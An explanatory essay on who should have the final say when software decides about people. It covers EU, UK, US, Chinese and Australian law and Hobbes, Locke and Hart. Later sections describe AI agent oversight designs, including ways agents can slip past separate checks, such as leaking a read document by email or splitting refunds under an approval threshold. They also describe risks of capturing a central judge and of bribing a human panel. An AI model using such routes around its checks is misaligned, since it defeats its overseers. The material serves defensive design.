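In a video streamed in January 2023, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta judged the video newsworthy and left it up. Meta's Oversight Board then issued a binding order to remove the video and a nonbinding recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

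The arrangement gives users more than a purely advisory body would, and Meta funds the Board through a trust to protect its independence. But Meta still controls the rules that produce the disputes. The benefits tribunal is similarly limited if it can restore one woman's allowance but can't make the agency stop matching people by name. The agency could then lose every appeal and keep making the same mistake, as long as few enough people appealed.

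### Which safeguards work on a software judge

Many of these safeguards assume that the second decision-maker won't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose the agency's software wrongly stops 50 payments and all 50 claimants appeal. A reviewer who works independently and misses one error in ten would leave 5 of them without their money. A copy of the same model, given the same instructions and file, might repeat 45 of the 50 errors. Random variation would lead it to reverse a few errors, but also some correct verdicts.

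Using another company's model for the appeal would probably help, but not if both models read the same wrong tax record. An independent appeal needs new evidence as well as a different judge. The agency can measure independence by giving both judges cases with known errors and counting how many they both miss.

A software judge may be too easy to change, whereas people worry that bad human judges are too hard to remove. If the agency can edit the software judge's instructions whenever the agency loses too many cases, that judge is no more independent than an official whom the agency can dismiss at will.

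| Safeguard | With a software judge | Why, or what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Transfers | Software can write reasons for every verdict, but auditors should rerun cases with changed facts to test them |
| Appeal on the merits to a person or tribunal | Transfers | The reviewer needs the original records, enough time and the power to restore what the claimant lost |
| Judicial review of lawfulness | Transfers | The court needs to see the instructions and rules in force at the time |
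| Approval before use, with later withdrawal | Transfers | The agency must retest each new version and count both kinds of error |
| Hearing | Needs redesign | The claimant must see the facts and be able to correct them before the verdict takes effect |
| Recusal | Needs redesign | Software won't step aside, so the agency must exclude suppliers with a stake in the result |
| Panel | Needs redesign | Members need different models and sources of evidence |
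| Appointment and secure tenure | Needs redesign | A body outside the agency should approve the judge and any change to its instructions |
| Appeal to a copy of the same model | Fails | The copy will repeat most of the original's mistakes |
| Fear of removal or disgrace | Fails | Software has no career to lose, so any pressure has to fall on the people who run it |
| Personal immunity | Fails | Software has no fear of lawsuits, so immunity would mainly protect its supplier |

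## What does the law say about who makes the final decision?

Few laws require a human to decide in every case. Most let software decide under certain conditions and give the person affected some way to complain afterwards. How well a law protects the benefits claimant depends on whether a human must make the initial decision, whether the claimant can demand a review, and whether the reviewer can change the result. The table compares seven sets of rules on these three points, as they stood in late 2026.

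| Rules | Must a human decide? | Can the person demand review? | Can the reviewer change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Yes, with three exceptions | Yes, by a human, where an exception applies | Yes, according to regulators' guidance |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No, but a human must be able to override the system | No, only an explanation | The person overseeing the system can |
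| UK data protection law | Usually not | Yes, by a human | The law implies it but doesn't spell it out |
| California, private employers and businesses | Yes for firing, otherwise no | Sometimes | Yes, where a business offers an appeal |
| China, courts | Yes | Yes, by ordinary appeal | Yes |
| Australia, welfare benefits | No | Yes | Yes |
| North Carolina, welfare benefits | Only a recommendation | Yes, by ordinary appeal | Yes |

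All these rules concern decisions about people. They wouldn't normally require anyone to approve a coding agent's command to delete a shared branch, so the companies that make such agents are largely free to choose who or what has the final say.

### Europe's ban on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects.

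Three exceptions allow software to decide alone: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person, but the Court has interpreted that phrase to include the same minimum rights.

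Stopping an allowance clearly has legal effects. The benefits agency has no contract with the claimant, and someone who needs the money to pay her rent is hardly free to refuse consent. An agency in an EU country would therefore need a law that allowed software to make the final decision.

In their 2018 guidance on Article 22, European data protection regulators expect the human reviewer to have the authority and ability to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data, including anything new the affected person provides. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but a right to contest a decision would help people very little if the reviewer couldn't change it.

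The regulators still count a decision as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result. Article 22 would therefore still apply to the agency if an official signed its daily list without reading it.

### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline because it considered the details a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

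The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant could have been left with no explanation of the score, because SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

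The law can treat the proposer as the decision-maker, even when someone else formally makes the decision. Suppose a private company estimates the probability that each claimant has hidden wages, and the agency almost always stops the payment when the figure exceeds 90%. After SCHUFA, the claimant could argue that the company made the decision when it issued the figure, and that it needed an exception under Article 22 before doing so.

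The ruling leaves two uncertainties. First, it concerned two separate organisations, and the gap that worried the Court is smaller when one agency runs both the software and the review. The regulators' guidance probably leads to the same result in that situation, but it has less legal authority than the ruling. Second, the Court didn't say how strong "strongly" has to be. The Polish clerks who changed fewer than 1 result in 100 look like a clear case, while the Wisconsin bail judge who departed from about a quarter of the recommendations does not. Between those two rates, the level of agreement is weak evidence, and an agency would do better to show a regulator how often its reviewers catch deliberately planted errors.

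Article 22 can also leave the claimant with fewer rights when an official has looked at her file than when nobody has. If an official spent two minutes on it and honestly missed the date of birth, a human has arguably been involved, and she loses the right to demand human intervention. She can appeal to the tribunal whether or not a human was involved, which is one reason an ordinary appeal is often more useful to her than a right aimed specifically at software.

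### A right to an explanation that someone can use

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what people can find out about such decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the customer wanted to know what that phrase meant.

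The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

With that kind of explanation, the benefits claimant would have seen the mistake at once. Her letter would have read, "Without the 620 a month from this employer, your payment would have continued," and she had never worked for that employer.

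A company that claims trade secrets must still give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The defendant in the Wisconsin COMPAS case had no such procedure when the developer kept its method secret. But the European right only helps people who ask for the information, and to ask they usually need to know that software made the decision.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

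In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The amendment would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, read this as a move away from the general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected on similar grounds.

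The proposal would have kept the three exceptions, so the new structure would have changed less than it suggests. The bigger practical change was to the contract exception. Regulators have read "necessary" strictly, so a lender that could reasonably have a person assess loans has trouble showing that it needs software to decide alone. The proposal would have let the lender use the exception even if a human could have made the same decision. It would have made little difference to the benefits agency, which has no contract to rely on.

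The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were less keen. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But an explanatory passage kept the Commission's point about contracts, that an organisation is not stopped from using software just because a human could decide.

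Such passages, called recitals, can guide a court's interpretation but aren't binding like the articles. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary favoring more reform, complained that much of what remained of the GDPR changes had moved into recitals and regulators' guidance. A lender that relied on a recital alone would be taking a risk.

At the end of June, a group of states led by Germany and Poland blocked the compromise, as EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). Some opposing governments thought the text didn't deregulate enough. That month, a draft report in the European Parliament largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

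The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations will start once Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the Council and Parliament agree, Article 22 and the Court's rulings still apply.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

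The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the problem through rules on how systems are designed. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits or to reduce or withdraw those benefits. The benefits agency's proposer and its software judge would very probably both count as high-risk.

The developer has to build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The agency, as deployer, has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Even these people may not catch mistakes, and the evidence from bail courts and job centres is discouraging.

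The AI Act requires that someone be able to intervene, but not that anyone approve each decision. An agency could probably satisfy Article 14 with a trained official who monitors the software and can halt it, while the software stops payments by itself. The agency would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts what software may decide alone.

The AI Act gives a claimant less than it gives the official. When a decision seriously affects her, Article 86 lets her ask the agency for a clear explanation of the decision's main elements and the system's role in it. The article doesn't let her demand a new decision, but she might use the explanation to prepare an appeal under other laws.

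The Act comes closest to requiring a human verdict in its rule on remote biometric identification, which covers, for example, a system that matches faces on a street camera against a watchlist. The organisation must not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 4% would get through. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, however, when both look at the same blurred picture.

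EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match is most likely to lead to detention in these settings. The rule also doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's account, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* notes that the deal of 7 May also fixed dates for people's right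 under Article 26(11) to be told when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

The Commission had originally wanted the start date to depend on when technical standards were finished, so that companies would know how to comply. EDRi replies that the EU weakened the Act before key safeguards had begun to apply, and taught powerful companies that they can wait for a rule to be reopened. Both arguments have some merit. If an agency starts using a software judge in January 2027, only older laws, chiefly the GDPR, will govern who decides for almost a year.

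### Britain permits what Europe bans

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own copy of the GDPR, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with rules that took effect in early 2026. Organisations may now let software make significant decisions about people in most cases, provided that they tell the person affected about the decision and let that person respond, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so an agency that automated disability benefits would have less freedom than one that only checked wages.

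The British reform goes further than the Commission proposed, since automated decisions in ordinary cases no longer have to fall under one of the three exceptions. A claimant still has a right to human review, but only after her payment has stopped. If she doesn't read the letter, or has moved because she couldn't pay the rent, nobody ever has to look at her case.

The Act does improve on Article 22 in one respect, by defining a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". This puts into law a standard that EU regulators could only recommend. But the Act also allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to specify cases in which human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. They could use that power to rule out a two-second glance, or to declare a particular department's routine good enough.

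### California's rules for employers

In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work, SB 7, in October 2025. Such a ban is stronger than a right of appeal because a human has to act before the worker loses the job. But it has the same weakness as Article 22. A manager who clicks "confirm" on a list of names from the software has arguably made a decision, and the worker will struggle to prove otherwise.

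The state's privacy regulator has already written a more demanding test in a separate set of rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If no such person is involved in significant decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education or health care, the business must tell people that it uses the software for these decisions and generally let them opt out.

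A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the result. Under other exceptions, people may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal for some decisions about hiring and allocating work. The regulations cover businesses, not state agencies, so a Californian benefits claimant could not rely on them.

California's test is useful even outside the state because an investigator can check whether a manager saw anything apart from the software's output and whether she could have rejected that output. The European phrase "based solely on automated processing" leaves a court to decide what to check.

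### Courts reserve the last word for people

Lawmakers have been firmest about keeping the final decision with a human when it comes to judges. The AI Act treats software that helps a court to research or apply the law as high-risk, and recital 61 adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Because this is in a recital, it isn't an enforceable ban on software judges. National constitutions and procedural laws do more to rule them out, usually because they were written on the assumption that a judge is a person.

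China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in guidance issued in December 2022. AI may assist judges but may not decide cases in their place, however far the technology advances. Its output can serve only as a reference, and the judge remains responsible for the judgment. People using the courts may also decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. Outside the courts, China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and refuse a decision made by software alone.

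The guidance is clear about who decides but less protective of the judge's freedom to disagree. It also encourages courts to use software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. Such a warning may catch a corrupt or careless ruling, but it may also make a judge hesitate over a correct ruling that is unusual, just as the Polish clerks hesitated to overrule their software.

In *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, a 2026 article on fair trials, Farooqui argues that human rights law already implies a right to a human judge and that states should now make it explicit. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an "independent and impartial tribunal" without saying that its members must be human. The drafters had no reason to specify this in 1950, and the European Court of Human Rights has not yet had to decide whether it is required. Farooqui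 relies partly on Europe's bar associations, which called in 2021 for a right to a human judge at every stage of proceedings, and on a UN expert on judicial independence who took the same view.

The claim that no software could satisfy Article 6 is harder to accept. Farooqui says an algorithmic judge couldn't explain its reasoning in accessible language, but current models write clear reasons, though nobody can be sure those reasons produced the verdict. The objection about independence is stronger, because whoever can edit a software judge can change its rulings. Farooqui's definition is also less strict than the title suggests, because it requires humans either to make final judicial decisions or to "superintend" them. A court that let software draft every ruling for a judge's signature might claim to meet it.

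### Does a decision need a mind?

An Australian case raises the problem that if no human thought about a matter, the law may conclude that nobody decided it. In 2014, the tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter offering to settle his debt for A$839,115.43, a figure that the letter described as including interest. An official had entered details into a computer system that generated standard letters, and had not checked the result. Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office then said the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest.

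The Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two votes to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority held that a decision ordinarily needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had concluded that Pintarich needn't pay the interest, so there was no decision for him to enforce.

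Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with how agencies now make decisions, and that people should be able to rely on the plain words of an official letter. His view seems fairer to the taxpayer, who could not have known what the official was thinking. It also fits better with the Canadian ruling that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's advice, although that case was about carelessness, not whether a legal decision existed.

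If the majority's test is taken literally, an agency whose software stopped the benefits claimant's payment could deny having made any decision that she could challenge. If an automatic letter later promised to restore the money, the agency could disown that too. Parliament can prevent this by passing a law that treats the software's actions as the agency's own. Australia's social security legislation does this by treating a decision by an authorised computer program as one made by the head of the department. A claimant can therefore ask an official to review it and then appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace the decision with its own.

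Australian welfare law does not require a human to be involved in the initial decision, but it gives the claimant access to a person who can overturn it.

### Notice, challenge and correction in American states

In the United States, welfare recipients' strongest protection comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which predates any AI law. The Supreme Court held that before a state cuts off welfare benefits, it must offer the recipient a hearing with an impartial decision-maker who gives reasons. At such a hearing, the claimant could have pointed to her date of birth and kept her flat. In 1976, the Court required less for disability benefits, which the government may stop before holding a hearing.

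Rules written specifically for AI often add surprisingly little. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a study published in November, examined 49 governance documents from 19 states and asked whether a person could learn that AI had influenced a decision, challenge it and have it corrected. They also interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina on AI. Thirty-one of the documents came from North Carolina and only one from each other state, so the study can't rank the states or show which of them protect people best. Its detailed findings are about North Carolina alone, as of 8 September 2026:

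| Protection | What North Carolina had in place | What its July 2026 plan recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Agencies must tell people whom their AI may affect, but nobody can enforce this | Disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027 |
| Challenge | No AI-specific right | A channel for public feedback by December 2026 |
| Correction | No AI-specific right | Staff in each agency to pass on problems by December 2027 |

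The rule on notice shows why it matters who can enforce a duty. The state's policy instructs agencies to inform people but creates no enforceable right against the state. If an agency forgets to tell a claimant, she has no grounds to sue. The plan also says AI should not make final decisions on benefits, but this is only a recommendation and comes with no new way to complain.

Most of the duties that had taken effect, such as keeping inventories of AI systems and setting up oversight teams, gave information to the state itself. Gaikwad and colleagues call this "visibility-first governance". This is partly because a governor can order an inventory without the legislature, but a right that people can enforce usually needs legislation. A complaints office also needs staff and money, and one council member said that mandates come from the budget, not the strategic roadmap, which makes recommendations.

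Reports from other states suggest, but don't prove, similar habits. Oklahoma and Texas also favoured inventories, and Illinois and California described their reports as first steps. Colorado has gone further with a May 2026 law that replaced an earlier AI act and takes effect in January 2027. It gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. A government can withdraw protections granted by memorandum as quickly as it granted them, which is an argument for putting them in statutes, even though that takes longer.

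Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and published plans may win public trust before people have protections they can use. They call this "legitimacy before protection" and present it as a risk to test, not something they have observed. The state's deadlines offer a test. If the feedback channel lists an office with the power to act, and the benefits disclosure includes instructions for appealing, the plan will have been a step toward real rights. If officials instead cite the plan as proof that people are already safe, the warning will look justified.

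The study's model-assisted coding matched human coding on 97% of a sample, and people made all the judgments about legal force. But Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed no claimants, and they acknowledge that older laws may protect people whom the AI policies leave out. In North Carolina, someone whose public assistance stops can read her case file and have a county hearing, a state hearing and then a court review. But if nobody has told her that software matched her to another woman's wages, she may spend the first hearing trying to prove she reported her own income correctly.

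## Does there have to be a single final judge?

A claimant in North Carolina who loses her county hearing can appeal to a state hearing and then to a court, but her appeals eventually end, as they do in every system. In *Leviathan. The Second Part* (1651), Hobbes concluded that a state needs one authority whose decisions nobody else may judge, because he worried that disputes would otherwise never end. Some engineers now want to send every action of an AI system through one decision point for a different reason, which is that they worry separate checks will miss something. Neither argument establishes the need for a sovereign judge, one whose verdicts are binding and cannot be reviewed.

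### Hobbes's regress

Hobbes imagines people escaping a state of war by agreeing with one another to hand their right of self-government to one man or one assembly. The new sovereign promises them nothing. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that if subjects disagreed about whether the sovereign had broken a promise, there would be "no judge to decide the controversy", and they would return to the fighting they had set up the sovereign to prevent. He therefore gives the sovereign the right to settle every dispute about law or fact. Subjects can't even accuse it of injustice, because they authorised whatever it does.

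Chapter 29 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* deals with the design faults that destroy states from within. One is the belief that the sovereign must obey its own laws. If it must, someone has to judge whether it has broken them, and that judge becomes the real sovereign. The second sovereign then needs a third to judge it, and so on without end. Hobbes avoids this regress by denying that the sovereign is bound by its own laws.

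Hobbes's theory leaves more room for appeals than this suggests. The sovereign can be an assembly that votes, and it can appoint one magistrate to review another. In Hobbes's terms, the benefits agency's software judge would be a minor official, and parliament could let a tribunal overrule it without starting a regress. To use his argument to make that judge unreviewable, someone would have to treat the software as the state itself.

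### A judge in his own case

John Locke replied in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that an absolute ruler leaves people in the condition they were trying to escape. People set up governments largely because those who judge their own cases favour themselves. An absolute ruler may be fair when two subjects quarrel, but when a subject complains about the ruler, the ruler judges his own case and the subject has nobody to appeal to. Locke thought that people who accepted this would be guarding against each other while feeling safe with a ruler who was far more dangerous.

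The objection applies more to some of the agency's decisions than to others. If two separated parents both claim an allowance for the same child, the agency has little stake in which of them gets it. But if a claimant says the agency wrongly stopped her payment, the agency is a party to the dispute. Even if the software has no self-love, the agency writes its instructions and saves money when the software rules against her.

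Locke still had to say who decides whether a government has betrayed its people, and he answered that the people do. If the ruler wouldn't accept their judgment, they could "appeal to heaven", which in practice meant revolt. Hobbes would have seen this as a return to war. Locke showed what is wrong with making the ruler the final judge, but he didn't find a way to do without a final judge.

### Final but fallible

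In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out, against theorists who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is, that a judge can have the last word and still be wrong. He compared a court to the official scorer in a game. Players can keep score without a scorer because the game has a scoring rule, and an official scorer is supposed to apply that same rule. If the scorer miscounts, his ruling stands, but it is still a miscount. If he awarded points however he liked, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

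On Hart's account, an auditor at the benefits agency can find that a final verdict was wrong, count it as an error and make the agency fix the way it matches names, even if the case itself stays closed. She could not do this if a final verdict were right by definition.

This is less comforting to the claimant whose case stays closed. A rule that nobody can enforce protects her only if the judge follows it anyway, and Hart relied on judges treating the rules as their own standard of conduct. Software probably doesn't do this in the sense he meant. The agency would need outside checks to make the software follow the rules, as a sense of duty is supposed to make a human judge follow them.

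Justice Robert Jackson made the point about fallibility more bluntly in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a US Supreme Court case about when federal courts could re-examine convictions that state courts had upheld. He wrote of his own court, "we are infallible only because we are final." He added that a reversal doesn't prove that the higher court's decision was more just. He thought a super-Supreme Court would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

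A final court is final because it comes last in the sequence of appeals, and adding another court above it may not help much. Suppose an agency makes 40 wrongful stops, and each level of appeal corrects half of the remaining mistakes without making new ones. The first appeal leaves 20, the second 10 and the third 5. Each level takes about as long as the one before but helps half as many people, and real appeals also introduce some errors, so at some point it is reasonable to stop adding levels.

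### How far the regress argument goes

Hobbes was right that each dispute has to end somewhere, but that doesn't mean all disputes must end with the same judge, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean everyone has the same mother. A tribunal can make the final decision on whose wages the tax record shows, a higher court on what the income rule means, and parliament on what the rule will be next year.

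Institutions can also check one another in a circle. In 1895, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax, and in 1913 the Sixteenth Amendment allowed Congress to impose one. The amendment overrode the Court's ruling for future taxes, but the legislators who adopted it couldn't reopen the 1895 case, and the Court still interprets what they wrote. It is hard to say which of them is sovereign, and the country has functioned without an answer.

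A defender of the regress argument could reply that two final judges may each claim the same case. This happened in May 2020, when Germany's Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about the European Central Bank's bond purchases. Each court thought it had the last word. The bank supplied documents explaining how it had weighed the effects of its purchases, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases went on. Nobody established which court was supreme, and the disagreement did not lead to violence.

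Software designers can't rely on diplomacy of this kind. If two judge components disagree about a payment, the system must still either pay or not pay when the payment is due, so someone must set a rule in advance. Liu's default in LERA, under which nothing runs without approval, is one such rule. Another is that the payment continues until the tribunal has ruled. Either rule would end the deadlock without making any judge sovereign.

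The regress argument therefore supports having a stopping point for each dispute and a default for when judges conflict, but not giving one judge the unreviewable last word on everything.

### Why engineers want one decision point

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives an example of how separate checks can fail. Two AI agents share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each can see only its own part of the accounts. If both spend at once, each follows its rules, but together they spend $105,000. In Sterling's design, the agents can only propose spending. A "meta-agent" that sees the whole budget approves or rejects each proposal, so it would approve the first and reject the second.

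*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that work inside a company. Companies already have four layers of security. The network layer controls which services can communicate, the identity layer establishes who is acting and with what permissions, the endpoint layer controls which machines may run the work, and the data layer controls who may access which records. Each layer commonly makes its own decisions. An agent may have permission to read a confidential document and also to email people outside the company. If it reads the document and then sends an email, it can leak the contents, even though each check was correct for the step it covered.

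Splitting an action into pieces causes the same problem. A customer-support agent that needs approval for a large refund could issue several small credits instead. Delegation also hides information that a check needs. When a bank's agent acts for an employee who is acting for a customer, it should have only the permissions that all three share, but a check based only on the agent's login can't identify them.

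Tallam therefore adds a fifth layer, the "reasoning plane", which makes the decision and leaves the other four to enforce it. It has access to the agent's plan, the chain of delegation and what has happened so far in the session. Besides allowing or denying an action, it can pause the action, send it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the request, postpone it or reverse something already done. For example, once the agent has read the confidential document, the reasoning plane could withdraw the agent's permission to send external email. If any layer that must act before an action can't carry out its instruction, the action doesn't go ahead.

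The benefits agency could run into the same difficulty. Suppose its judge stops a woman's allowance in the same week that a separate judge at the housing office stops her rent support. Each may have applied its own rule correctly. But if the law guarantees her household a minimum income, the two verdicts together break the law, and neither judge has the information to detect this. A single judge deciding both cases would detect it, but would also control everything the household lives on.

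A less drastic change would provide most of the benefit. Both judges could check a shared record of the household's income and reserve an amount in it before either verdict took effect, so the second would see what the first had done. The two spending agents could reserve money in the same way. Sterling acknowledges that engineers already use techniques to reduce such failures, but wants a mathematical guarantee against them. A shared record with strict reservation rules might provide one for a simple budget. A guarantee against leaks would be harder to provide, because the danger depends on what the agent read and what it plans to write. The examples make a strong case for one complete view of the facts, but a weaker one for a single judge.

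They give no reason why the judge's decisions should be final. Sterling describes a version of the system in which a human with authority over it can overrule the meta-agent, even to approve an action that breaks a fixed rule, and the system records the override.

### What a single decision point puts at risk

Tallam built the core of the reasoning plane and tested it on simulated agents and security layers. The core computed the correct permissions in all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator didn't have. Decisions took about 5 to 15 millionths of a second on average, so the core would hardly slow an agent down. These results show that the code follows its specification. Tallam acknowledges that the complete system has not been tested against live attacks.

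A complete system would also depend on other people's software. The best time to catch the leak is when the agent forms its plan, but few of the programs that run agents let an outside judge see the plan. Nearly all let a judge step in just before an action takes effect. A judge that can intervene only then would provide a fraction of the protection Tallam describes.

The larger risk is that everything depends on one component. Tallam writes that an attacker who took over the reasoning plane would control every decision, and that this "would be catastrophic". The proposed safeguard is a tamper-evident log, kept secure by something outside the reasoning plane. Since the same inputs should always produce the same decision, an auditor could rerun old cases, and any mismatch would show that the judge had departed from its recorded policy. But if the attacker had changed the policy, or an official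 had written a bad one, every rerun would still match. Sterling's proofs have the same limit, because they guarantee only that the system enforces its rules, whether or not those rules are good.

### Dividing the power instead

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, consider a setting where a single judge would be hard to install. Their agents belong to many people and firms and do business with one another on the open internet, so no owner is entitled to set the rules for everyone. They worry that such agents would together plan, carry out and evaluate the work, with no human able to see what was going on. They propose splitting these jobs among three branches.

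Agents write the rules for each piece of work. A proposal needs at least five sponsors, then a debate, then a vote in which at least 60% of the agents take part and rank all the options. The result is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can read and that runs as written. Software then carries out the work within the contract and freezes anything that looks abnormal. People judge disputes. Every agent traces back to a human owner who has put down money and who pays if the agent misbehaves.

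The human judges sit on an Override Panel. Ruan and Zhang require at least five members and recommend seven. No member may judge a case involving an agent they are associated with, or be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row. A two-thirds majority can take away a member's deposit. These rules answer Locke's objection better than most designs do because they keep people from judging their own cases.

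They still have a final judge, however. The Panel can freeze agents, punish their owners and amend the constitution, apparently including the parts that limit the Panel. Hobbes would have called it the sovereign. An earlier working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), proposes a similar final judge, a "Judicial DAO" that hears disputes before any irreversible action. Ruan acknowledges that the theory doesn't yet explain why everyone should accept what such a body decides.

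The Panel's protection against bribery is also weaker than Ruan and Zhang suggest. With seven members, each would deposit a seventh of the value of the job at stake. By their formula, a briber would have to bribe five members, at a cost of at least 71% of the job's value, so they conclude that bribery would be economically irrational. That is true for someone who stands to gain half the job's value, but someone who could take all of it would still make a profit. Other penalties or the risk of getting caught might deter them.

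Dividing power does make some failures survivable. If the agents pass a harmful rule, an automatic check against the constitution may reject it, and if the Panel is slow, the software can still freeze suspicious work. But Ruan and Zhang accept that no defence remains if the Panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile. They also assume that four official "clerk" agents are trustworthy. These clerks register identities, run debates, supply evidence and turn agreed rules into code, so a dishonest one could influence all three branches.

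Nobody had tested the design when Ruan and Zhang published it in April 2026. They had run small pilot studies with mock contracts, and their main experiments were still in progress. Those experiments will compare 200 agents under four arrangements, from no governance to all three branches. Halfway through, Ruan and Zhang will add 15 hostile agents and remove 20 of the most reputable ones. A program following fixed rules will stand in for the human judges, so even a good result would be weak evidence of how a real Panel would behave. Ruan and Zhang note that the simulation will make the judges look more consistent than people are.

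So no experiment yet gives grounds for preferring either design. The two also conflict less than they seem to, because Tallam wants one judge to apply the rules, while Ruan and Zhang want different bodies to write, carry out and judge them. The benefits agency could do both, with one decision point with access to the whole household's income, a parliament that writes the rules and a tribunal that can reverse the verdict.

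### When more judges help

Another way to avoid relying on one judge is to have several decide the same case. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published what people now call the jury theorem in 1785. If each judge is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If each appeal judge is right 90% of the time, as assumed earlier, a panel of three is right 97.2% of the time and a panel of five 99.1%. Accuracy gets closer to 100% as the panel grows.

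The theorem also implies that if each judge is right less than half the time, a majority does worse than one judge alone. This matters for human approval because only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's study blocked the planted dangerous command. A majority vote among three such people, judging independently, would block the command about 5% of the time. If any one of the three could block it, they would do so about 35% of the time. A panel of inattentive people should therefore give each member a veto instead of taking a vote.

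A veto has its own cost. Suppose a judge misses 11% of dangerous actions, as auto mode's did in that study, and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones, a figure chosen for illustration. Three independent judges of this kind would perform as follows:

| Rule for approving an action | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 11% | 5% |
| At least two of three approve | 3.4% | 0.7% |
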